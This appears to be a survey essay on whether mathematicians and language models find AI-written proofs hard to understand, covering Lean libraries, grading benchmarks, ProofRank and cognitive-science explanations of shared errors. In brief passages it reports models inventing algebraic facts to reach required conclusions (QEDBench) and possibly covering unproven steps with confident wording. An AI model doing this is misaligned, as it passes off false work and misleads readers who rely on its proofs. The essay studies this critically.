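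*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared whole libraries instead. It counted inline claims, which are facts that an author states and proves inside a larger proof. For example, if an author shows partway through a proof that a certain number is even, later proofs can cite that fact only if the author makes it a separate lemma.

Four AI-written libraries had between 0.81 and 3.22 inline claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in Mathlib and two other human-written libraries. The AI libraries' typical proofs were also two to three times as long. This fits Aryal's results. The AI systems stated many intermediate facts inside their proofs but less often turned them into lemmas that a reader would see again.

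The purpose of a library matters too. Mathlib's community keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, within the AI range. A person or model proving a single theorem has less reason to create reusable lemmas. But in the AI libraries, 14% to 37% of results are also marked private, which stops other files from using them. Only 3.3% are private in the archive, so one-off purposes don't explain this difference.

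Names can be another obstacle. Aryal trained a simple language model on Mathlib's code and found that OpenAI's code was harder for it to predict than Mathlib's. About three quarters of the difference came from the names of lemmas, assumptions and definitions. But the human research projects were also much harder to predict than Mathlib, and almost as hard as OpenAI's code. Most of the difference may simply come from authors not following Mathlib's naming conventions.

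### What agents choose to work on

AI agents may also produce badly organised proofs because they seldom reorganise them. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) replayed the histories of nine collaborative Lean proof projects written by people. At each saved change, they gave the unfinished project to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2, asked the model to take the next step, and compared its changes with what the people had done.

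The agents mostly filled gaps marked with "sorry", which Lean lets an author write in place of a missing proof. Between 59% and 92% of the agents' modifications were to items containing "sorry", compared with 19% of people's. People also removed items at least eight times as often as the agents did, and their typical edit to an existing item was 20 characters long, compared with 84 to 150 for the agents.

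People worked more on the densely connected lemmas in the middle of a proof, which link basic facts to the main theorem, while the agents worked more on the parts close to the basic facts or the final result. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' edits had no direct connection to anything else the agent changed at the same time, compared with 38% of people's edits.

This suggests how a correct proof could end up poorly organised. If agents fill gaps one by one and rarely delete or rearrange anything, nobody may notice that five proofs contain the same argument. But Gyevnár and DeDeo acknowledge that filling gaps is a reasonable response to an instruction as vague as "take the next step". An agent explicitly told to simplify the middle of a proof might do it well. Gyevnár and DeDeo also didn't test whether the agents' versions were harder for people to read.

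### Too much detail in the wrong places

Some of the best evidence about human readers comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. For its second batch, in June 2026, about 30 specialists refereed 39 solutions to ten problems. The solutions came from four AI systems and were at most 12 pages long. At least two referees read each one, without knowing which system had written it.

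In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report a recurring complaint that the solutions tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail but pass quickly over the most difficult ones. Some stated that a crucial claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain the result. Srivastava told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that the referees had noticed an unusual "texture", with many citations for routine steps and less detail where it mattered.

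Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, suggests that AI-written proofs emphasize the wrong steps because of how models are trained. A model has seen routine steps many times, so it can easily write them out in full, but it has seen few examples of the new step. Another possibility is that the model couldn't prove the hard step and covered the gap with confident wording. The proof would then be missing an argument, and rewriting wouldn't fix it. Researchers could check whether the same pattern is just as common in solutions that referees accepted as correct. If it is, poor emphasis is probably a writing habit.

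The complaint would also be more convincing if referees had read human and AI solutions without knowing which was which. Mathematicians sometimes write "by standard arguments" too, and a referee who expects an AI solution to hide gaps may be more likely to notice the phrase there.

Missing citations can make even a familiar argument hard to follow. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a published proof. Several of their solutions copied the proof's terminology and even its labels but never cited it. A reader who got stuck would not have learned from them that a fuller explanation existed.

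The referees did find some solutions essentially flawless. Seven of the ten problems received at least one acceptable solution, and a new approach to a problem about random processes impressed them. Specialists can therefore read at least some short AI-written research proofs.

Wrong solutions also take up readers' time, since finding the flaw in a bad proof can take as long as checking a good one. For First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, the organisers could give an incorrect solution a negative score, while a blank answer received zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this scoring makes the burden of reading incorrect proofs part of the test.

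### How much of the difficulty is the mathematics?

Most mathematicians might still be unable to follow a perfectly written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of that, so even experts will have to learn new material to follow every part.

Human-written proofs can be just as hard to read. On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another expert, Brian Conrad, had already been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. So slow reading alone isn't evidence that a text has the faults people associate with AI.

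To separate the possible causes, researchers could give different versions of the same proof to specialists who know the background equally well.

| Possible cause | What to change |
|---|---|
| Length | Remove results that the proof doesn't need, but leave the rest as it is |
| Missing lemmas | Turn repeated or important inline claims into separate lemmas |
| Unfamiliar route | Write a human proof and an AI proof in the same style and at similar length |
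| Poor emphasis | Shorten the routine steps and explain the hard ones more fully |
| The mathematics itself | Teach readers the background first, then test them on the clearest version |

The last row is the hardest to test, because a better explanation may always be possible. If specialists understood an edited version much faster, the original writing was clearly part of the problem. If they didn't, the mathematics might be difficult, or the editors might not have found the right explanation yet.

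### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about how much readability matters once a computer has checked a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can understand and share. They point out that for most of history, a mathematician could prove a theorem only by understanding the ideas that make it true.

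Their argument depends on what makes proof special as a reason for belief, which is that mathematicians don't have to take anyone's word for a theorem if they can read its proof. In principle, anyone can check the argument alone. Ordinary proofs allow this despite gaps and small mistakes, because readers who understand the ideas can find and repair them. A Lean proof that nobody understands gives certainty without this kind of insight.

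Nobody has to take Alpöge's word for the Riemann hypothesis either, because anyone with enough computing power can check the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people had compiled the code within about a day, and several independently written programs had accepted the proof. But people who run the check still have to trust the software, and they learn only that the theorem is true.

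De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians already rely on one another for results outside their own fields. But in those cases, somebody usually understands each part of the argument. The Riemann proof may have parts that no person has yet understood.

Another response is that understanding can come later. On 7 October, Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of OpenAI's new proofs, but that the race to understand them had just begun. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas could use them to do new things. Aaronson also wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but he doesn't think a result has to wait for it. This disagreement is separate from the one about the word "proof".

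Some early attempts to explain such results are encouraging. In July 2026, Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, on social media without an explanation. Boldt records that Tao published a "digestion" of it the next day. The first draft of Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof also appeared the day after the proof was released, and the second draft works through the simplest case in full. But the Jacobian counterexample was short, and Aaronson expects that it will take years to extract the ideas from the Riemann proof.

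Mathematicians are much more likely to come to understand the proof of a famous theorem than that of an obscure one. Hundreds of them want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but some of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October may never be read carefully. Boldt thinks that people who report AI-written mathematics should understand it fully and write an explanation themselves. By that standard, OpenAI would have needed people to explain the solutions to all 372 problems before releasing them.

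## Do models understand each other's proofs?

Models can often judge whether another model's proof is correct, and AI agents have translated long research proofs into Lean. A person who did either would probably understand the proof, but a model could do both without grasping the main idea. Models also accept some proofs with missing steps and object to conventions that specialists take for granted. No published experiment seems to have tested models and mathematicians on the same AI-written research proof, so it's unclear whether they get stuck in the same places.

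### What would count as understanding?

A mathematician who understands a proof can do more than agree that it's right. The table lists six things such a reader could do, along with ways to succeed at each without understanding much.

| Task | How a reader could succeed without understanding | Tests on models reading models' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the proof is correct | Compare it with a known solution | Many, mostly on competition problems |
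| Find a gap | Object to anything unusual | Small tests and individual cases |
| Summarise the main idea | Repeat the introduction | Some, on competition problems |
| Reuse a lemma | Read the lemma's statement and ignore its proof | A large study of reuse, but mostly of theorems that people wrote |
| Adapt the method | Solve the new problem in another way | Only indirect tests |
| Translate the proof into Lean | Replace a hard step with a different argument | Many translations, but little testing of what the translator understood |

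Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the others. A referee can find a fatal mistake early in a proof without knowing what the rest is for, and a student can summarise a famous proof without being able to check it.

### Grading proofs

Google DeepMind's IMO-GradingBench, from 2025, contains 1,000 proofs of problems from mathematical olympiads, which are competitions for school students. Each proof comes with a reference solution and an expert's grade from 0 to 7. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that a cheap model is good enough to grade these proofs as pass or fail if it can see the reference solution. But a model with a reference solution can do much of the grading by comparing the two texts, and a new research result has no reference solution.

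Models do much worse on harder material. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (October 2026) compared model graders with human graders on research-level solutions, some in prose and some in code. On code, the models agreed with people 54.2% of the time, and the researchers' own grading procedure raised this to 63.3%. If the graders only had to choose between pass and fail, tossing a coin would give 50% agreement. Even when the code is in Lean, a grader has to decide whether it proves what the problem asked.

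On prose, the same procedure reduced the number of wrong solutions accepted by one model, Luna-6, by a factor of up to 2.5. But the models also rejected more correct solutions, and their overall agreement with people didn't improve. A model can become stricter without getting better at telling good proofs from bad ones. Suppose experts judge 50 of 100 solutions correct, and a model accepts 25 wrong ones and rejects 5 correct ones. It agrees with the experts on 70. If the procedure reduces the wrong acceptances to 10 but raises the wrong rejections to 20, the model still agrees with them on 70.

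Models may also be worse at grading their own work. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by some of the same researchers. That study found that models were nearly as good as humans at judging whether proofs were correct, but could do worse on their own solutions. This may be because a model that relies on a false lemma while writing will often accept the same lemma while checking. A different model should be a better checker, although strong models from different companies share many errors.

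Grading scores also go out of date quickly. The 2025 study produced a small model trained to grade proofs. When Petrov and colleagues tried it on newer solutions, it was right 71.5% of the time, below its original accuracy. They think it did worse because the problems were harder and stronger models had written the solutions. A grader that does well on one generation of proofs may therefore miss the subtler mistakes in the next.

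A fluent proof can mislead a model. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes QEDBench, a test from early 2026 in which model judges sometimes gave near-perfect scores to false derivations. Some of the models writing solutions had invented algebraic facts to reach the required conclusion. A judge that follows an argument closely should notice an invented fact, so these judges were probably relying partly on how the proofs looked.

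### Missing steps and unstated conventions

The kinds of mistakes graders make are more informative than their total scores. Petrov and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B check 200 model-written solutions to competition problems, first for the right final answer and then for whether each step followed. They compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's and settled the disagreements by hand. By this count, GPT-OSS-120B was right on 93.5% of the solutions. In 10 of its 13 mistakes, it accepted a solution that left out an important step.

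Most of those ten solutions used a method that could plausibly have led to a correct proof, so GPT-OSS-120B may have been judging the method more than the argument. A tired human marker might do the same. The true error rate could be higher, because the researchers only examined solutions on which the two models disagreed. If both models overlooked the same gap, the solution counted as correctly graded.

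Models can also make the opposite mistake and see a gap where there isn't one. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step proof checker on 11 valid and 10 invalid research-level proofs. It found that models often treated harmless notation as an error because they didn't know the field's unwritten conventions. Such text may be hard for models but easy for specialists. However, a mathematician from a different field could easily make the same objection, so the difficulty may come from being an outsider rather than from being a model.

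The same system also made mistakes when it oversimplified how a complicated outside theorem applied to the proof. First Proof's referees and Dana Moshkovitz complained about similar passages in other AI-written proofs. Steps that depend on an outside theorem may therefore be hard for both models and people, because they have to understand a second text as well as the proof. This is only a guess based on separate reports about different proofs.

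### When one model checks another

First-hand accounts from mathematicians are anecdotes, but they cover research proofs that the larger tests leave out. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how Q. Tang used AI to help write a paper on a conjecture about whether two mathematical bases coincide. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify, a separate checking tool, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the proof.

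OSVerify runs on leading models, so the failed reviews don't show that such models can't follow the proof. The models may have needed a better procedure or more time. Asking an ordinary chatbot three times to "check this proof" apparently doesn't make it examine the proof thoroughly.

The same notes report that OSVerify found a significant mistake, confirmed by experts, in each of eleven papers by OpenAI on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of them, but the papers' main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. A proof can contain a wrong step and still have a sound overall argument, so a reader who finds the mistake may understand less of the proof than one who knows how to repair it. These selected successes also don't show how often OSVerify misses errors or raises false alarms.

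In another case, an author designed a workflow in which Claude models and GPT-6 Astra found the proofs for a paper, wrote them in Lean, and reviewed each other's work. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) says that the author read the main text in full, reviewed the proofs in the appendix, and checked the main definitions and statements in Lean. Since Lean checked nearly every step, it's hard to tell how much the models' reviews contributed.

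Moshkovitz's exchange with Astra about the Unique Games proof is better evidence that a model can explain a difficult proof, because Astra couldn't have copied its answer from a single passage. But a reasonable answer to one question falls far short of explaining the whole proof, and the company that released the proof also developed Astra.

### Which proof is easier to follow?

Petrov and colleagues also built ProofRank, a benchmark that compares correct proofs by how they read. It uses 382 competition problems with known answers and compares two models' proofs only when both are correct. Three of its measures apply to individual proofs.

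The first is conciseness. GPT-OSS-120B shortens each proof as much as it can without changing the argument, and the score is

compressibility = words in the original / words in the shortened version

A 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words scores 3.5, the average score for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This measure penalises only text that a reader could do without, whereas a word count would also penalise a proof that is long because the problem is hard.

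The other two measures, computational ease and cognitive simplicity, come from GPT-OSS-120B, which reads two proofs of the same problem and picks one. Computational ease means avoiding long calculations and lists of cases. Cognitive simplicity means being easy to follow, which depends on how advanced the techniques are and how many connections the reader has to make.

To check the measures, three of the paper's authors and an outside annotator with Olympiad-level experience compared pairs of proofs. Two readers scored 100% on a pair if they agreed, 50% if only one had a preference, and 0% if they preferred different proofs. Two readers who each picked a proof at random would average 50%.

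| Measure | Agreement between two people | Agreement between the automatic measure and people |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Computational ease | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% | 85.3% |

The model agreed with people about which proof was easier to follow about as often as people agreed with each other. This is some of the best evidence that models and people have similar views about the clarity of AI-written proofs, but it comes from only about 90 judgments by three people who designed the benchmark. They also used such checks to refine their instructions to the model, so agreement might be lower on new proofs. An outside annotator agreed with the designers 81.8% of the time on 22 pairs, but the paper doesn't compare the model with that annotator.

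The result depends heavily on asking the model to compare two proofs. When a model instead scored each proof separately from 0 to 10, its agreement with people about cognitive simplicity fell to 66.1%. This might help explain why GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings of code matched people's only moderately well, since it scored each piece of code separately. An author who wants a model's opinion on clarity should probably ask it to compare two versions.

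GPT-OSS-120B rated its own proofs among the hardest to follow, so it doesn't seem to have favored its own style. The differences in ratings between models were small. The judge would choose a proof by the highest-rated model over one by the lowest-rated about 65% of the time.

Asking models for an easier proof didn't help much either. It raised the typical model's rating by 66 points, so the judge would pick the new proof over an ordinary one only about 54% of the time. Asking for a harder proof had a much larger effect. Models may already write these proofs about as simply as they can, or they may be unable to identify what would make a proof easier.

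Ease of reading can also be a warning sign, because a proof that skips the hard part is easy to follow. When Petrov and colleagues included incorrect proofs, ratings rose for most of the weaker models, because many of their wrong solutions were simple, high-level arguments. ProofRank avoids this problem by removing incorrect proofs first, but a mathematician reading a new proof doesn't know in advance whether it's correct.

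None of the annotators had to use the proofs. They and the model may prefer the same proof but still get lost at different lines, so their agreement doesn't show that they find the same steps difficult. The problems were also at high-school level, and everyone involved knew the background.

### Picking out the main idea

ProofRank also had a model, GPT-OSS-120B, summarise the main techniques in other models' proofs and then group the proofs by approach. To test the groupings, the researchers had it regroup smaller samples of the same proofs. It made the same decision as before about whether two proofs belonged together for 88.6% of pairs when it worked from summaries, and for 79.4% when it worked from the full texts.

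The summaries therefore seem to have kept what mattered for grouping and removed distracting detail. But a model could be consistent without being accurate, for example if it always grouped proofs by whether they used trigonometry, even when the trigonometry was incidental. The researchers inspected the groups and found them sensible, but they didn't compare them with groups that people had made independently.

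A reader who understands a proof should be able to tell which parts are essential, but models sometimes fail to. In another part of ProofRank, a model had to solve a problem using a particular technique from a human solution, and GPT-OSS-120B judged whether it had. On a sample of 100 correct solutions, GPT-OSS-120B was wrong about nine, in which the solving model had tried the technique and abandoned it or had used it only for a minor step.

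This part of ProofRank also comes closest to testing whether models can adapt a method. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on this task as they did on accuracy. But the models received a description of a technique rather than a proof that used it, so the test measures how well they apply a named method, not how much they learn from reading another model's work.

### Do models build on the same theorems as people?

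Mathematicians show that they can use a result by building on it. A December 2026 study compared people and AI agents in this way, using a measure called compression debt. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written news summary based on the study's abstract, describes the measure as how much of a proof is written out in full rather than split into named lemmas that later work can use. For example, if two 400-line proofs contain the same reasoning, but one puts 380 lines into ten named lemmas and the other puts everything inside a single theorem, the second has more debt.

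Names matter because they save a lot of space when they build on each other. If ten definitions follow an expression, and each uses the one before it twice, writing out the last definition in full takes 1,024 copies of that expression. *Compression is all you need* (2026) argues that this kind of compression, through layers of definitions, lemmas and theorems, distinguishes the mathematics people value from all the other possible formal deductions.

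The study covered 156,127 theorems in Mathlib, 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents and the main theorems of 51 projects led by people. Every group of authors was less likely to build on a theorem with more compression debt. After the researchers accounted for theorem length, the theorems that agents built on had the same amount of debt as those that people built on. But the agents' own proofs had much more debt and were roughly twenty times as long as human proofs of statements of similar length.

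This pattern doesn't establish that agents and people find the same proofs hard to use. In Lean, an author can cite a theorem after reading only its statement, however long or badly organised its proof is. A theorem with a lot of debt may be one that few people need, such as the final result of a specialised project. Agents may also have learned from Mathlib which theorems people usually cite. Either explanation could produce the same pattern even if no reader struggled with a proof.

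Most of the theorems in the study were also written by people, so the result is little evidence of how well agents use each other's work. Agents and people can have the same average debt and still choose different theorems. When Gyevnár and DeDeo gave agents unfinished human projects, the agents chose to work on different parts than people had.

The twenty-fold difference seems to conflict with Aryal, who found that the typical theorem in OpenAI's projects took about as many steps to prove as one in human research projects. One possible reason is that Aryal counted all the theorems in each project, while the compression-debt study compared the main ones. A person who has proved all the necessary lemmas can often finish the main theorem in a few lines. An agent that does much of the work inside the main theorem would produce a very long proof of it, even if its other proofs were of normal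 length. The two studies may also measure length differently. Aryal attributes most of the extra length in OpenAI's proofs to automated tools.

Later review and editing are unlikely to close a gap of this size at the usual rate. According to Barlark, they shortened human proofs by only a few percent over several years. At 5% per round, a proof would need almost 60 rounds to shrink to a twentieth of its length. But models can rewrite proofs much faster, as Claude did when it helped to shorten the Riemann proof. So agents may be able to cut much of the excess length from their proofs when asked, even if they rarely do it on their own.

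### What does a translation into Lean show?

Translating a proof into Lean is demanding because Lean doesn't accept "clearly" or "by a standard argument". The translator has to fill in every step the original author left out. In this respect, a successful translation is much better evidence of understanding than a favorable grade.

Progress has been fast. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) had one copy of GPT-5 write proofs and another check them, then had the first translate the accepted proofs into Lean. People did part of the translation, and it took much longer than Le Duc and Liberti had expected. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to *AI科研成果井喷，人类科学家何为* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 半月谈, about 10,000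 agents found the solution in roughly 88 hours and OpenAI's system translated it into Lean in another 17.

But a translator can fill in the steps without using the original idea. For example, a written proof that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 might pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on, to make 50 pairs of 101. A model could translate this by having the computer add all the numbers. Lean would accept the result, even though it leaves out the pairing idea. A reader who had understood the original proof could reuse that idea for a sum of any length, such as the numbers from 1 to 1,000.

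A translation can even succeed when the original proof is wrong, because the translator may find another way to reach the line after a false step. Le Duc and Liberti make this point about their own method, in which a person checks that the assumptions and conclusion of the Lean version match the written theorem, and Lean checks everything between them. If both checks succeed, the theorem is true, but the written proof could still contain a mistake.

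The formal statement may also not match the original problem, for example if a model misreads the problem and then translates its misreading accurately. Leech and colleagues reported that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed the match for the Lean proofs in OpenAI's October release.

An experimenter could test understanding better after the translation by weakening one of the theorem's assumptions and asking the model which steps fail, before letting it use Lean. The experimenter could also ask it to prove a similar theorem and check whether the proof uses the same idea. A model that had grasped the idea should know where to start, while one that had only filled in the steps would probably have to search for a new proof. Comparing the model with a copy that hadn't seen the original proof would show how much the proof had helped.

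### Comparing where mathematicians and models get stuck

The Ramanujan Challenge, in which people and models graded the same solutions, is the closest existing comparison. The grades don't show where a reader got lost, so researchers would need to track people and models as they read the same proof.

Researchers could start with ten AI-written research proofs that came out after the models' training and are short enough for specialists to read every line. Each proof should have a Lean version that follows the written argument closely, so that the researchers know which steps are valid. The readers should include specialists in the subject, mathematicians from nearby fields, and models from several companies. At least one model should come from the same family as the model that wrote the proofs, because models may be worse at checking their own solutions.

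Readers would mark each numbered step as one they could justify, one they couldn't justify or one they thought was wrong. They would then write out the justification for a random sample of the steps they said they could justify. This would catch readers who misunderstand a step without noticing. The researchers should also remove a necessary step from some copies of the proofs to see which readers notice.

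When readers get stuck, the researchers could give them hints in a fixed order, first a missing definition, then a missing calculation, and finally the purpose of the step. If a definition usually helps the models but the mathematicians need to know the step's purpose, the two groups have different difficulties, even if they stop at the same line.

Suppose a proof has 60 steps, and a mathematician and a model each get stuck on six. If the steps that stopped one were unrelated to the steps that stopped the other, they would have 0.6 steps in common on average, and three or more only about 1% of the time. Because some steps are hard for everyone, researchers would also need to measure the overlap between two mathematicians and between two models for comparison.

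For more detail, researchers could record mathematicians thinking aloud as they read and compare the transcripts with the models' reasoning traces. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, recalls using similar transcripts from programmers in a PhD thesis on how people understand code. A reasoning trace may not reflect what affected the model, however, so the hints and written justifications would be better evidence.

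An easier first experiment could use the 39 solutions from First Proof's second batch, which specialists have already refereed. Researchers could ask current models to write a referee's report on each solution, then count how many of the specialists' objections the models also make. They should use models that haven't seen the original reports, and have specialists check any new objections, since a model might find a real gap that the referees missed.

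## What could explain both the shared and the separate difficulties?

Models and people often choose the same wrong answers to everyday questions, but they tend to fail on different exam questions and visual puzzles. A good explanation has to cover both facts, and there are four main candidates. More than one could be true, because different mistakes can have different causes, but each predicts something the others don't.

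### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that models learn to continue text written by people, and so learn the mistakes in it too. If this is the main cause, models should mostly make mistakes that are common in human writing, and rarely make ones that people never make.

Another possibility is that experience sways any system that learns from examples. People have seen many pots of soup get warm on a stove, and models have read about many, so both may wrongly expect soup on the table to get warm when someone turns on the stove, without having copied the mistake from anyone. If so, a model's errors should depend on what it has read. A model that learned from stories about a world where stoves freeze food should wrongly expect the soup on the table to freeze, even if the stories contained no faulty reasoning.

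People and models may also share some limits. A problem that requires using eight facts at once is probably harder for both than one that requires three. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) describes why such limits might be unavoidable. A flexible reasoner reuses the same building blocks in many combinations. Its representation of a blue object in the upper left therefore overlaps with that of a blue object in the lower right, and the two can interfere. If shared limits are the main cause, the order of difficulty should be the same for people and models, even if one can solve harder problems than the other.

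The last explanation is that people and models have different limits. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that three constraints shape human thinking. Lives are short, so people have to learn from few examples. Each person has one brain with fixed processing power, so people break problems into parts. Nobody can copy one brain's contents into another, so people teach and write. AI systems can train on many lifetimes of experience, use more computers and copy what they have learned.

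Griffiths gives the example of a Rubik's cube. A computer can solve one from any position in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and have intermediate goals, such as completing one side. If different limits are the main cause, the difficulties of models and people should differ more as models improve, and should become more alike again when both have to work under the same limits.

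### Two procedures can give the same wrong answer

The chance of snow and wind tomorrow can't be higher than the chance of snow, but people often rate a combination as more likely than one of its parts. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. The usual explanation is that people rely on a rule of thumb, such as judging likelihood by how closely a description resembles a typical case. Snow and wind together sound like a winter storm, so they seem likely.

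*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes instead that people follow probability theory but random noise disturbs their estimates. If the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of five percentage points, a person who reasons correctly will still rate "snow and wind" as more likely than "snow" about 39% of the time.

Repeating a question can help show whether a wrong answer came from a rule of thumb or from noise. Someone using a rule of thumb should usually make the same mistake again, while noise alone should often change the answer. Noise of this simple kind also can't make people wrong more than half the time. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study of everyday stories, people tended to repeat their mistakes, which suggests that noise wasn't the only cause.

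Language models also show content effects in logic, meaning that the truth of a conclusion affects whether they judge an argument valid. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked ten models whether short arguments were valid. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, it recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of those with a false one. It correctly rejected 98% of invalid arguments with false conclusions, but only 68% of those with true ones. These two gaps average about 35 percentage points. When the model could write out its reasoning, the average gap fell to 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 21 points to 1.

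The researchers then looked for the cause inside the models. They found a "direction" for validity by taking a model's average internal activity when it judged arguments valid and subtracting the average when it judged them invalid. They found a direction for truth the same way. In the two Qwen models, the similarity between the directions averaged 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the truth direction to a model's activity could flip its judgment of whether an argument was valid. Models whose two directions were more alike also had larger content effects.

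To explain people's difficulties, Bertolazzi and colleagues favor dual-process theory, in which fast intuition competes with slower, deliberate reasoning. Time seems to help people as it helps models. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), an early version of Lampinen and colleagues' study, cites a 2005 experiment in which people relied more on their beliefs when they had to answer quickly.

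The two explanations might still describe similar mechanisms. An overlap between truth and validity could be part of how fast, intuitive judgment works in people, but researchers can't test this by adding a direction to a person's brain, as they can with a model. The experiment therefore shows how a model can make a human-like mistake, but doesn't establish that people make it in a different way.

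### One procedure can give different answers

The converse is also possible. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) discusses the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt". It is grammatical, but readers often struggle to tell who ate the malt.

Suppose two readers use the same procedure. They remember each noun as it arrives, then match each verb to the most recent noun that doesn't yet have one. "Chased" goes with the dog, "loved" with the cat and "ate" with the rat. A reader who can remember three nouns will get this right, but one who can remember only two will have forgotten the rat by the time "ate" arrives. They give different answers only because one has more memory, so they would give the same answer if they could write the nouns down.

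Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes such cases using the distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Someone who never learned Mandarin lacks the competence to understand it, while someone who loses track of a long sentence in their own language has usually reached a limit on performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models.

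Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer:

- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers, the changes that fooled them also made the picture look more like a dog to people.
- **Give people machine limits.** Some classifiers label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". They can only choose from a fixed list, and people who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict.
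- **Adapt the task to each.** People can recognise an object from a small piece of a picture, but fail abruptly if the piece gets any smaller. Classifiers seemed to get worse gradually instead, until researchers used pieces chosen for the classifiers.

Some comparisons between models and people don't meet this standard. For example, the short time limit in Kirchner and colleagues' main study makes it hard to tell whether people's mistakes came from poor understanding or haste.

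A difference that survives such adjustments is more likely to be a real difference in competence. Firestone's example was an experiment in which nine image networks could learn to tell whether two shapes touched, but did little better than chance at telling whether they were the same. Even this conclusion may have been premature, because the failure of a few networks doesn't show that all networks of that kind will fail. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argued in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that, contrary to earlier suggestions, networks might not need feedback connections for visual reasoning.

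### Inheritance or experience?

Mistakes that people rarely make are a good way to tell whether a model inherited its difficulties from people or developed them through its own training. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers should start from the task a model was trained on, which is mainly predicting the next word of internet text. If this training shaped the model, it should do better when the right answer is common text, even on tasks where how common the text is doesn't matter.

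They found this pattern in GPT-4. It correctly counted 30 letters, but also answered 30 when there were 29. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. It decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely text and 13% when it was unlikely.

A likely reason GPT-4 miscounts 29 letters is that 30 appears in text much more often than 29. It probably didn't learn the mistake by reading people who had made it. This supports the experience explanation, although the experience is of text rather than of the world. McCoy and colleagues expect people to show weaker versions of most of these effects, but they didn't test any people.

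Training a model to reason reduced the problem without removing it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer task. The models in both studies are now old, and current ones may do much better.

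There is also some evidence that a model's biases depend more on pretraining, when it learns from large amounts of general text, than on later fine-tuning, when it learns from examples of how to follow instructions. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases in two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and swapped the fine-tuning examples between them. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning.

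This fits inheritance, since models read most of their human text during pretraining. But it fits experience equally well, and the two models also differ in design. Their original fine-tuned versions even had opposite biases on one test. The test measured how much a believable conclusion helped a model accept a valid argument, with positive scores matching the human pattern. T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, so reading human text doesn't guarantee a particular human bias.

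### Failures without a human counterpart

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many kinds of mistakes that researchers have found in models. The table sorts some of them by whether people make similar mistakes. The sorting is approximate because the survey groups mistakes mainly by type of reasoning.

| Failure | What models do | Do people do it? |
|---|---|---|
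| Content effect | Reason worse about abstract or unfamiliar topics | Yes |
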